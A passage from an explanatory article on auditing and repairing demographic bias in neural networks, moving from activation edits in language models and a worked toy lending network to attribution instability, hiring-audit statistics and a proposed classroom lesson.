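v is the activation, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v · u measures how far v lies along it. b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the example network, let the direction be h2 alone. The northern average is 0.5 and the southern average is 0, so b is 0.25, and the edit sets everyone's h2 to 0.25. This is the ablation that approved both twins. In a network with thousands of neurons, the edit changes one direction and preserves everything at right angles to it.

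Removing the direction by setting the value along it to 0 worked in early trials on two models, but damaged Google's Gemma 3 so badly that it could no longer give valid answers. With the midpoint instead, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 in two sizes of Gemma 3.

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, take the opposite approach and strengthen neurons. They ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and found that 45 questions were enough. They use integrated gradients to find the neurons that support the right answer, then multiply those activations by a constant whenever the model runs.

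On the smaller of two Llama models, strengthening changed the BBQ score for race from −0.043 to −0.026, while a method that deletes bias neurons changed it only to −0.044. On the larger model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 57.8% to 54.9% with strengthening and to between 46.6% and 50.0% with deletion. But on a harder science test, the same model's score fell from 61.1% to 58.4% with strengthening and rose to 63.0% with the deletion of gender neurons.

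An example from Pan and colleagues shows why it is worth checking the probabilities behind the scores. The model has to continue a story about an Eritrean man. It originally gave a probability of 84% to his taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to his looking for a car to steal. After strengthening, each had a probability of about 50%. This counts as an improvement on the benchmark, where the best score is an even split between the stereotype and its opposite, but the model had become over four times as likely to describe him as a thief.

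### Does an edit hold in realistic decisions?

If an edit targets the right part of a network, it should also work on cases that weren't used to find that part. Karvonen and Marks tested this on hiring. They took real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest that the applicant was a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each person. The prompts included instructions not to discriminate.

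With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The models' written reasoning did not help trace the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex for 63 CVs, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

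Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions in short, artificial scenarios written by a language model, then applied the edit to the real CVs in four open models. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when they replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The name and the university seem to affect the decision through the same internal signal. The evidence for this is strong because the directions came from prompts that had nothing to do with universities.

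Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved the bias in two smaller models by removing a set of race-related directions, but that this edit generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every word position, which may explain their better result, though the models and tasks also differed.

Their edit covers only two races and two sexes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found that language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. Alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and the representations of race and gender towards higher odds. An employer that corrected only the race and gender directions would still disadvantage disabled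 applicants.

In another test, *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) asked three models to guess a patient's race from medical notes that contained only indirect clues, such as language or country. Changing neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated the most common wrong guess in all three models. Changing neurons linked to the indirect clues worked less well. Eliminating a wrong guess doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, because a different wrong guess can replace it.

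### Equal decisions with a group signal inside

A model can also treat two groups equally while its hidden layers distinguish them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, one associated with Black Americans and the other with white Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name.

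The average difference between the paired activations grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the growth as amplification of a racial signal. However, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so most of the growth between those layers seems to reflect a general increase in activation size.

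To find out whether the signal could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × average difference

Researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates white names from Black names. Shifting layers 18 to 24 toward Black names with an α of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Shifting applications with Black names toward white names had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5, the shift toward white names had the larger effect, and in Llama 3.1 the method didn't reliably reverse decisions.

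An α of 40 is very large. Suppose h3 in the example network had an output weight of 0.01 instead of 0. Moving to the north would then raise an applicant's z by 0.01 through h3, which would almost never affect a decision. Multiplied by 40, the same signal would add 0.4 to z and turn the southern twin's refusal into an approval. The mortgage experiment likewise shows that the middle layers can respond to an enlarged race signal. It doesn't show that race affected the original decisions, and the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it hardly did.

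As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so the same α produced a smaller disturbance. Differences taken from later layers reversed every approval when added at layer 24 with an α of only 10, but they were also larger. A shuffled signal of equal size, as in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, would separate the effect of race from the effect of a large disturbance.

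The researchers also looked for a race feature with ready-made sparse autoencoders at four layers and found none. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may be too small to isolate it. An and colleagues had an easier task because they trained their autoencoders on faces and captions in which gender was often obvious, whereas the only clue to race in the mortgage applications was a name.

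## What a trace cannot show

Activation patching traced the southern applicant's denial to the neuron h2. But the lender can give the twins the same decision by changing any one of at least five numbers, two of which are outside h2, so the trace does not show that the unfairness is in h2 or that any repair must start there.

### Five repairs for one gap

The twins still have an income of 0.6 and a repayment record of 0.5. Each row changes one number and leaves the rest of the example network alone:

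| Number changed | Northern z | Southern z | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | −0.3 | northerner |
| Postcode's weight into h2, from 1 to 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | neither |
| h2's output weight, from 2 to 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | neither |
| h2's bias term, from −1 to −0.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 | both |
| Output neuron's bias term, from −1.5 to −1.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | both |
| Decision cutoff, from 0.5 to 0.42 | 0.9 | −0.3 | both |

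Anyone who tested only these twins would accept all five repairs, and would probably prefer one that gives both applicants the loan. Now take a poorer pair, with an income of 0.3 and the same repayment record of 0.5. The original network refuses both, with a z of −0.3 in the north and −0.9 in the south. The last two columns apply each change to the earlier population of 2,000 applicants:

| Number changed | Who gets the loan at income 0.3 | Northerners approved | Southerners approved |
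|---|---|---|---|
| None | neither | 62.5% | 28.1% |
| Postcode's weight into h2 | neither | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| h2's output weight | neither | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| h2's bias term | northerner | 92.5% | 43.1% |
| Output neuron's bias term | northerner | 72.5% | 45.1% |
| Decision cutoff | northerner | 70.6% | 41.5% |

Changing a bias term or the cutoff closed the gap for one pair but opened one for another. The change to h2's bias term also widened the gap in approval rates from 34 to 49 percentage points.

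Postcode affects z only through h2, with one weight leading into h2 and another leading out. Setting either weight to 0 stops postcode from affecting any applicant. Shifting a bias term or a cutoff changes how much income an applicant needs, but postcode can still affect z, so the gap moves to applicants near the new requirement. The exceptions are extreme shifts, which switch h2 off for everybody or give every applicant the same decision.

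If the lender only sets postcode's weight to 0, it approves far fewer northerners than before and still refuses the southern applicant. If it also sets the output neuron's bias term to −1.1, everyone needs an income and repayment record that add up to at least 1.05. In each half of the city, 45.1% of people meet that condition, including the southern applicant.

The unfairness can't be traced to a single number. Setting postcode's weight to 0 removes the whole gap of 1.2 between the original twins, and so does setting h2's output weight to 0. Crediting each weight with the gap its removal closes would give a total of 2.4, twice the actual gap. The refusal also depended on the cutoff, which isn't on the path. A trace can identify the path, but choosing which number to call the cause, on or off the path, requires a judgment about which one should have been different.

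### Another training run, another explanation

A trace also describes only the network traced. Suppose the ten old loan files record each applicant's branch, and every northerner used the northern branch and every southerner the southern one. Postcode and branch are then identical columns, each with its own weight. The loss is lowest when the two weights add up to 1.79, the weight postcode had on its own, and any split of that total gives the same loss.

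Because the columns are identical, both weights have the same slope at every training step, so the difference between them never changes. If the random starting values are 0.3 for postcode and −0.1 for branch, training ends with weights of about 1.1 and 0.7. Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights. Both models give every northerner a score of 0.8 and every southerner 0.4, but an auditor would name postcode as the more important feature in one and branch in the other.

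The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues studied it in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) by training networks in pools of 100. Within a pool, they varied only the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the dropout pattern (which neurons training switches off at random). They then kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best.

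Some of these equally good networks gave different predictions for the same case. Others gave the same prediction but, according to four attribution methods, for different reasons. Varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement between predictions, even though it left fewer networks close to the best. The data were spoken letters, waveforms and pictures, so the results don't show how often two equally good credit models would give different predictions for the same borrower. Apicella and colleagues also warn that different attributions don't prove that two networks work differently inside.

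An explanation for a refused applicant may include advice, such as "raise your income to 0.75". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such advice, derived from one model, can fail on another equally valid model. If the lender retrains the network before the applicant reapplies, she may reach that income and still be refused.

### Why no ranking can have everything

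Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that the trouble with postcode and branch has no complete solution. They write φj(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, for example the average size of its Shapley credits, and define three things one might want from a ranking of features:

- It is faithful to model f if it puts j above k whenever φj(f) > φk(f).
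- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that training can produce a model f in which postcode is more important than branch and a model f′ in which branch is more important. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say postcode above branch. Because it is stable, it ranks them the same way for f′. But branch is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must put branch above postcode, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts branch above postcode instead, the same argument applies with f.

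The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever two correlated features play symmetrical roles in the data and training is random and does not inherently favor either one. Each order then comes up half the time.

Correlated features must also be similarly important for retraining to reverse their order of importance, though the paper's subtitle mentions only collinearity. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and no retraining reversed the order.

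Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, rather than neural networks. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

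The survey calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that reverses only slightly more than 10% of the time. But the test can also flag pairs that it shouldn't. A pair whose true reversal rate is 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding 10% in a sample of 20 models, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but not that most rankings are unreliable throughout, since a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair.

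Neural networks ranked features less consistently than boosted trees in a direct comparison on breast tumour measurements, which have 30 features and therefore 435 pairs of features. With 20 networks, the order of 380 pairs (87%) was unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for boosted trees. Estimated Shapley values also contain random error, so the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times. Only 47 pairs were unstable, and 18 when each estimate used more samples, so most of the instability came from retraining.

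Some of the instability may have come from the test data, which also changed from run to run. Holding the test data fixed reduced the count for boosted trees from 162 to 102, but the paper gives no such figure for networks. Correlation between features can't explain all of the instability either. By the researchers' own grouping, about 69% of the pairs consist of correlated features, so at least 18% of all pairs were unstable even though their features were not grouped as correlated.

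### What this does to a proxy audit

Many proxy audits check whether a suspect feature, such as postcode, ranks above a legitimate one, such as income. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the two are correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single model will flag the proxy about half the time. Two auditors who each train a model on the same data with different random seeds can reach opposite conclusions.

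The same thing can happen to the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five related kinds of income, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 people refused. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might hardly notice, but a switch between income and postcode would matter much more.

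The paper's phrase for such an audit, "coin flip", describes the situation before training. Once a network is in use, its weights and thresholds are fixed, and another auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same ranking. If the southern applicant complains about the network that refused her, the trace through h2 is a sound answer. But because of the theorem, an auditor cannot carry that ranking over to next year's version or treat it as a fact about lending in the city.

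An auditor can also test correlated features together. In the model with identical columns, changing postcode alone lowers a northerner's z by 1.1 or 0.7, depending on the training run. Changing postcode and branch together lowers it by 1.79 in both runs.

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's importance over all of them. In the two-column example, the averages for postcode and branch would both approach 0.9, and the report would call them tied. The variance of an average over M models is 1/M of the variance for one model. The number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

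M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Δ is the true difference in importance between two features, and σ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next.

On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging worked less well for the largest perimeter and largest area of the tumour cells, which have a Δ/σ of about 0.15. The formula gives 120 as the number of models needed for this pair, and averages over 25 boosted-tree models still gave conflicting orders 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but only 50 were trained, so there was presumably just one such average and no second one to compare it with.

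Averaging loses the ranking of features within a correlated group. This doesn't matter for postcode and branch, but if postcode ties with income, the auditor still cannot tell which of the two the lender was relying on. The average also describes what models of this kind tend to do, so it may not fit the model that refused a particular applicant. Averaging also requires extra training, which is easy for a table of loans but infeasible for a large language model.

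Boosted trees may need the remedy for a reason that doesn't apply to networks. The companion paper *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so whichever of two correlated features the trees use first keeps its lead. In the two-column model, the random starting weights had much the same effect.

### Patterns that no single decision contains

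A trace of the southern applicant's refusal cannot show whether the lender refuses southerners more often, because the trace would be the same if she were the only southerner who had ever applied. To find out, an auditor has to count many decisions, and the answer depends on which ones the auditor includes.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,197,168 job applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which usually led to rejection.

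Over all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. The researchers then did the same calculation separately for each position, counting a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
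|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the best-treated group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

A vendor's total can hide adverse impact at individual employers. Suppose one employer's model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and another employer's model does the reverse. Each has a ratio of 0.67, but the vendor's total is 100 out of 200 for each group. The Bommasani study compares this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses. A total can also hide low ratios without an exact reversal, or any reversal, if a few positions with low ratios are combined with hundreds whose ratios are close to 1. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid almost all of the adverse impact, except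 in architecture and engineering.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, and the figures in the table are already corrected for them. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would count as having an adverse impact on Black applicants. But about 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 did. They think the true numbers are higher.

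Bommasani and colleagues found all this from scores, recommendations and self-reported race, without tracing anything inside the models. An earlier study that did look inside, paid for by pymetrics, was more reassuring. Outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. This small sample may not have included any of the worst models. Also, a constraint that holds on training data may not hold for later applicants.

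Another pattern appears only across employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four results had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Each of those rejections could have an ordinary explanation.

The study could not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, and it notes that adverse impact doesn't by itself make a practice illegal. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, a summary for general readers, says that the tools "increase racial bias". That goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants for the same positions. The counts show which models were affected, but someone would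 have to trace those models to find out which game or weight was responsible.

New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the city's official example seems to pool data from different positions and employers. A vendor could pass such an audit despite all of these disparities.

### Where the trace stops

Several studies in Popoola and Sheppard's survey show that developers can make a model's explanations look unbiased while its decisions remain discriminatory. Even an accurate and complete trace leads back only as far as the data, so it cannot show where any bias in the data came from.

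The ten old loan files give a postcode weight of 1.79 whether the officers refused southerners out of dislike or because they had seen unpaid debts on paper forms that nobody copied into the files. Every gradient, attribution, patch and influence estimate is also the same in both cases, because all are calculated from the same files and weights. Auditors would have to read the paper forms or talk to the officers to find out why the southerners were refused.

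According to Popoola and Sheppard, inspecting weights and training data gives an auditor a stronger basis than explanations computed from outside the model. The auditor still has to make assumptions about causes.

Knowing the causes wouldn't settle the moral question either. If people in the south really did fall behind on their debts because the largest factory there closed, postcode would help to predict repayment. Two people could then agree about every number in the network and still disagree about the refusals, because one thinks a lender may act on any accurate prediction and the other thinks people shouldn't lose credit over a misfortune they didn't cause. The European court that banned insurers from pricing by sex did so even though it accepted the accident statistics.

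Or suppose the network stays the same but x3 stands for whether the applicant has a guarantor, someone who has promised to repay the loan if she can't. It is 1 if she has one and 0 if she doesn't. h2 now counts income a second time only for applicants with a guarantor. The twins get the same scores as before, and a trace attributes the refusal to the same neuron, but few people would call the result unfair. The original result was troubling because x3 stood for where people live and, in the divided city, carried information about their race, and neither fact is in the weights.

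Traces can still help in arguments about fairness, because people who disagree about what is fair usually disagree about some facts too. If a lender says that postcode only stands in for savings, an auditor can add savings to the inputs, retrain the network and see whether postcode still affects the scores. If someone suspects the old officers of prejudice, tracing a refusal back to the most influential training files gives a short list of cases to reread. And if copying h2 between twins changes nothing for any of a wide range of applicants, then postcode doesn't affect decisions through h2.

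Traces are also useful for checking repairs. After the lender lowers the cutoff to 0.42, both original twins get the loan, so comparing their decisions reveals no problem. But copying the northerner's h2 into the southerner's run still raises her z from −0.3 to 0.9. If the lender sets h2's output weight to 0 instead, the same patch has no effect. An auditor with only this pair could therefore tell that postcode still affects z through h2 after the cutoff is lowered, before seeing any of the poorer southerners who would be refused because of that effect.

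## Teaching students to trace bias

Students can trace a decision through the example network with pencil and paper. They can leave out the sigmoid, because at a cutoff of 0.5 the lender approves anyone whose z is at least 0. They then only have to multiply, add and compare. American schools now have standards on how neural networks calculate and standards on unfair outcomes, but little that connects the two.

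### What the standards cover

The Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) publishes model standards that most American states draw on for their own. In its new edition, CSTA (2026) sets some standards for every student and others for high-school students who choose a specialty, such as artificial intelligence. Each standard has a "boundary statement" that limits what teachers should expect:

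| Standard | Who | What students do | What they need not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-ALG-IM-10 | all high-school students | evaluate how written rules or training data can produce biased outcomes | audit companies' private systems or use advanced statistics |
| S1-AIN-DD-02 | AI specialty, level I | change training data to make a model fairer and more accurate | learn the formulas for fairness measures, or why the measures conflict |
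| S1-AIN-DS-06 | AI specialty, level I | follow a number through a neuron's weight, bias term and activation function | build a network from scratch or learn the formulas that pass errors back through it |
| S1-AIN-HR-09 | AI specialty, level I | compare a model's performance across groups and look for causes in its data, architecture and use | obtain private weights or prove the root cause of an inequality |
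| S2-AIN-HR-07 | AI specialty, level II | compare, for example, loan models tuned for different kinds of error | write code or calculate complex measures |

CSTA's *AI in the Foundational Standards* (2026) states that the analysis should "remain conceptual" for students outside the specialty, who also evaluate the source and representativeness of training data.

CSTA's *Specialty Progressions Charts* (2026) list 24 AI standards, and none requires students to trace a biased decision through a network. S1-AIN-HR-09 comes closest because it includes the model's architecture, but a student could meet it by comparing error rates. A student could also meet S1-AIN-DS-06 by tracing a number through a neuron in an example that doesn't involve people.

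The same separation appears in the guidelines of AI4K12, a project that supports AI teaching in American schools. AI4K12's *Big Idea 3 Progression Chart* (2020), still a draft, sets surprisingly ambitious goals for teaching weights. Pupils in grades 3 to 5 calculate the output of a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, the same size as the example network, although its neurons pass on only 0 or 1. In grades 6 to 8 they use a simple rule to adjust the weights of a one-layer network, and in grades 9 to 12 they train a network with several layers.

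The chart covers unfair bias in another section, under datasets. The example for grades 6 to 8 is a set of loan applications in which most of the rejected applicants lived in a town called Pleasantville. A model trained on them might reject everyone who lives there. This example is nearly the same as the ten old loan files, and a class that had just learned to adjust weights could watch a model develop this bias, but the chart doesn't include that exercise.

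Limited class time is one reason to set less ambitious goals. CSTA & AI4K12's *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of teachers, researchers and curriculum developers, assumes that high-school students get one year-long course for all of computer science, of which AI is only a part. Participants also thought the AI4K12 goals for grades 9 to 12 might be too advanced for high school, and that those for grades 6 to 8 might fit better.

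Teachers most often said that the hardest topics to teach were ethics and social impacts, and anything that requires strong mathematics. Tracing a biased decision requires some of both. Only 46% of high-school computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes one way to address this, a course in twelve American high schools that university staff teach while students stay in their own classrooms.

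Participants also supplied fifteen curricula and other teaching materials for comparison with the AI4K12 guidelines. None covered neural network structure or how weights are adjusted in grades 9 to 12, though four covered structure and two covered weights in grades 6 to 8. Fifteen volunteered examples are too few to describe American schools, but a teacher who wants high-school material on weights will probably have to adapt existing material.

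### What each way of teaching shows

| Approach | What students can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Acting out a network | how little information each neuron receives | differences between groups, unless the class counts decisions |
| Training a small network in a browser | weights changing as the loss falls | any effect on people, if the data are only coloured dots |
| Changing the training set | different data producing different decisions | the arithmetic in between |
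| Interactive twin comparisons | whether one feature changes a decision | proxies, and where the difference came from |
| Auditing a real system from outside | how a product in daily use treats people | weights, thresholds and usually the training data |

In MIT STEP Lab's *1.2 Neural Networks Lesson*, middle-school students act out the parts of a neural network over two 45-minute periods, including the step in which errors travel back through the network and change it. The lab covers fairness in a separate 45-minute lesson, *0.5 Investigating Bias Lesson*. Day of AI's *How Do Machines Learn?*, a high-school unit of two to three hours, includes both a role-play and a study of how imbalanced data can lead to unfair outcomes.

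Three students are enough to act out the example network. The student who plays h2 receives an income and a postcode, but never sees the repayment record and doesn't know how the output neuron will use her result. She subtracts 1 from the total and passes on 0 if the result is negative. The southern applicant loses her loan even though none of the students meant to harm her.

**Browser tools.** CSTA and AI4K12 suggest that high schools use TensorFlow Playground, a free website where students train small networks and watch the boundary between two classes move. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) write that Playground doesn't display each neuron's equation or accept a user's own data, so students can't train it on loan files. Their tool, also called NeuroViz, does both. It animates activations moving forward and errors moving back, and students can type in a new case and get a prediction.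 They can make a twin comparison by entering two cases that differ in one feature.

**Changing the training set.** CSTA's example for S1-AIN-DD-02 is a face-recognition model that does badly on some groups, which students improve by adding pictures of those groups. This exercise teaches under-representation well, but it can leave students thinking that more data always fixes bias. The ten loan files, which already have five northerners and five southerners, can show students the difference between too few files and unfair labels. If students add five more southern files, decided by the same officers at the same rate of two approvals in five, the postcode weight is still 1.79. If they instead change one southern refusal in the original ten to an approval, the weight falls to ln(4) − ln(3/2) = 0.98.

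Myers, Freed and colleagues (2020) describe an early prototype of an interactive tool for exploring bias in *Revealing Neural Network Bias to Non-Experts Through Interactive Counterfactual Examples*. They trained a network with three hidden layers on two-thirds of a set of 480 loan applications and kept the rest for testing. The tool grouped applicants by the similarity of their activations and let users switch every applicant's gender to see how the scores changed. Six experts tried it, two in AI and the others in sociology, design and human-computer interaction, and all six concluded that the network was biased.

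The researchers had falsely told the experts that some of them might have an unbiased version. Everyone had the biased one, so a person who always answered "biased" would have done just as well. One of the AI experts noticed that the tool doesn't show whether the bias comes from the data or the model. Four of the six wanted to switch other features as well.

The University of Pennsylvania's education school released four classroom-tested lessons in November 2025 in which high-school students examine real AI systems without coding (Penn GSE, 2025). One lesson is an audit of TikTok, and student audits have also covered shopping sites and travel apps. Students choose the question and collect the evidence themselves, which is closer to what a journalist or regulator does than any exercise with a made-up lender. Because they see the system only from outside, they usually can't tell whether a difference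 they find came from a feature, a label or a cutoff.

### What the studies have measured

Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to use NeuroViz and six other tools for five to seven minutes each. NeuroViz scored 81 out of 100 for usability, which was significantly higher than four of the other tools but not significantly higher than TensorFlow Playground, which scored 78. All the participants already knew how neural networks learn, and the study measured their opinions of the tools, not what they learned.

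NeuroViz also got the highest rating for trust, on a scale that included willingness to rely on a tool's output. That may not be a good result for a lesson on unfair bias, since a student would be wrong to trust a network more just because the animation is clear.

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates workshops at three government schools in New South Wales, with 205 students in Years 7 to 10. Students filled in anonymous paper surveys before and after the workshops, so the researchers couldn't match each student's two surveys. They can compare the averages of the two samples but can't tell how many students improved.

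None of this settles whether students can learn to trace a biased decision, or which approach teaches it best. A direct test would be easy to run. Before and after the lesson, students would look at an unfamiliar three-neuron network that treats twins differently, say which number they would change, and predict what the change would do to a second pair. Another class would take the same test but spend the lesson time on an outside audit.

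### A lesson with the example network

The lesson below is a proposal and has not been tested in a classroom. It takes about two class periods and needs 25 cards. Each card lists an income and a repayment record, with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and every combination appears once.

1. **Predict.** Show the formulas and the original twins. Before calculating anything, students write down which number they think costs the southern applicant her loan. A written guess is harder to revise afterwards.
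2. **Calculate.** In groups of three, students play h1, h2 and the output neuron and work out z for both twins.
3. **Compare twins.** Each group marks the first line on which the two calculations differ. The students then copy the northern twin's h2 into the southern twin's last line and work it out again. She gets the loan, and they have done activation patching.
4. **Change one number.** Each group changes one weight, one bias term or the cutoff so that the twins get the same decision. Groups will come back with different repairs, some of which approve both twins and some neither.
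5. **Test new applicants.** Each student takes a card and works out the decision for a northerner and a southerner with those finances, first in the original network and then in the group's repaired one. A spreadsheet helps with the second round.
6. **Argue.** The class decides which repaired network is fairest.

Across the 25 cards, the original network gives loans to 16 northerners and 6 southerners. Postcode changes the decision on ten cards. The students with the other fifteen cards have each run a correct twin comparison and found no difference, so this is a good moment to ask them whether the network is fair.

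The repairs make for a real argument because no single change wins on every count:

| Network | Northerners approved | Southerners approved | Cards with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Postcode's weight set to 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cutoff lowered to 0.42 | 19 | 10 | 9 |

Setting the weight to 0 gives both members of every pair the same answer, but ten northerners lose their loans and no southerner gains one. Lowering the cutoff gives four more southerners a loan and takes none away, but the answers still differ in nine pairs. Some students will want to change two numbers, setting postcode's weight to 0 and raising the output neuron's bias term to −1.1. This gives ten approvals on each side, but six northerners lose their loans. Whether the lender can afford the extra loans depends on who repays, which the cards don't show.

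Once students have settled on an opinion, the teacher can keep the numbers the same but change what x3 represents, so that it records whether someone has a guarantor. Students who now accept the original network have to explain why they changed their minds, since the arithmetic hasn't changed.

### Errors to expect

The first mistake is to confuse the meanings of "bias". S1-AIN-DS-06 uses "bias" for the constant inside a neuron and S1-AIN-HR-09 uses "biases" for unfairness, so a student in the specialty course meets both within a few weeks. CSTA and AI4K12's glossary gives a third meaning, a systematic error in a model's behaviour. Calling the constant a "bias term" every time helps. Letting students set all three bias terms to 0 also helps, because they see the gap between the twins widen, which shows that the bias terms are not prejudice.

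Many students will propose deleting the group column. They can test this by acting out the divided city with twenty cards. Each card has the twins' finances and a postcode on the front, and the group, A or B, on the back. The class makes all the loan decisions with the cards face up, then turns them over and finds that eight As and two Bs have loans.

In step 4, students can change who gets a loan by moving the cutoff, without using any training data. This shows them that unfairness doesn't come only from data, which they might naturally conclude from teaching materials that discuss bias only under datasets. Students may also have strong views on the opening case in *Fuck the Algorithm*, the algorithm that assigned grades when Britain cancelled its university entry exams because of COVID-19. Even if a class decides that the data were at fault, somebody still chose to use them to assign grades.

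Students who look only for the largest weight can miss the source of bias. In the example network, the largest weights are the two 2s into the output neuron, and one of them belongs to h1, which treats the twins identically. Postcode's weight is only 1. The size of a weight also depends on units. If the lender recorded income from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the weights on income would have to shrink to 0.01 to give the same decisions, but income would matter just as much. NeuroViz has a setting that draws larger weights as thicker lines, which Sharma and Rawassizadeh describe as showing which connections have the most influence. Teachers who use it should warn students that line thickness is only a rough guide to influence.

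The belief that one neuron "holds" the prejudice may be the hardest error to correct, because the lesson itself leads students to h2. A teacher can correct it by replacing h2 with two copies, each with an output weight of 1. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but deleting either copy only lowers the northern twin's z from 0.9 to 0.3. She still gets her loan, and the southern twin is still refused. A student who deletes neurons one at a time will find that neither copy changes the twins' decisions, although together the copies account for the whole gap.

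Myers and colleagues suggest telling users that a network "believes" certain applicants are similar. This wording may make grouped activations easier to picture, but it encourages students to look for a prejudiced mind inside the program. Participants at the CSTA and AI4K12 meeting couldn't agree even on whether to say that computers "learn".

### Does a toy network teach the wrong lesson?

Researchers still disagree about whether stereotypes in language models depend on a few neurons or many, so a student who found h2 in ten minutes shouldn't expect to find its equivalent in a chatbot. Most students will also never see the weights of the systems used to make decisions about them. On this view, a class with two spare periods should use them for an outside audit.

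The counterargument is that students who have never seen inside a network can easily treat its output as the judgment of an intelligent being, or as something nobody can question. Participants at the CSTA and AI4K12 meeting often repeated that "AI isn't magic". The example network shows, in a way that a TikTok audit can't, that a refusal comes from sums, that people can change the numbers in those sums, and that a change that helps one applicant may do nothing for the next. All of this is also true of large networks.

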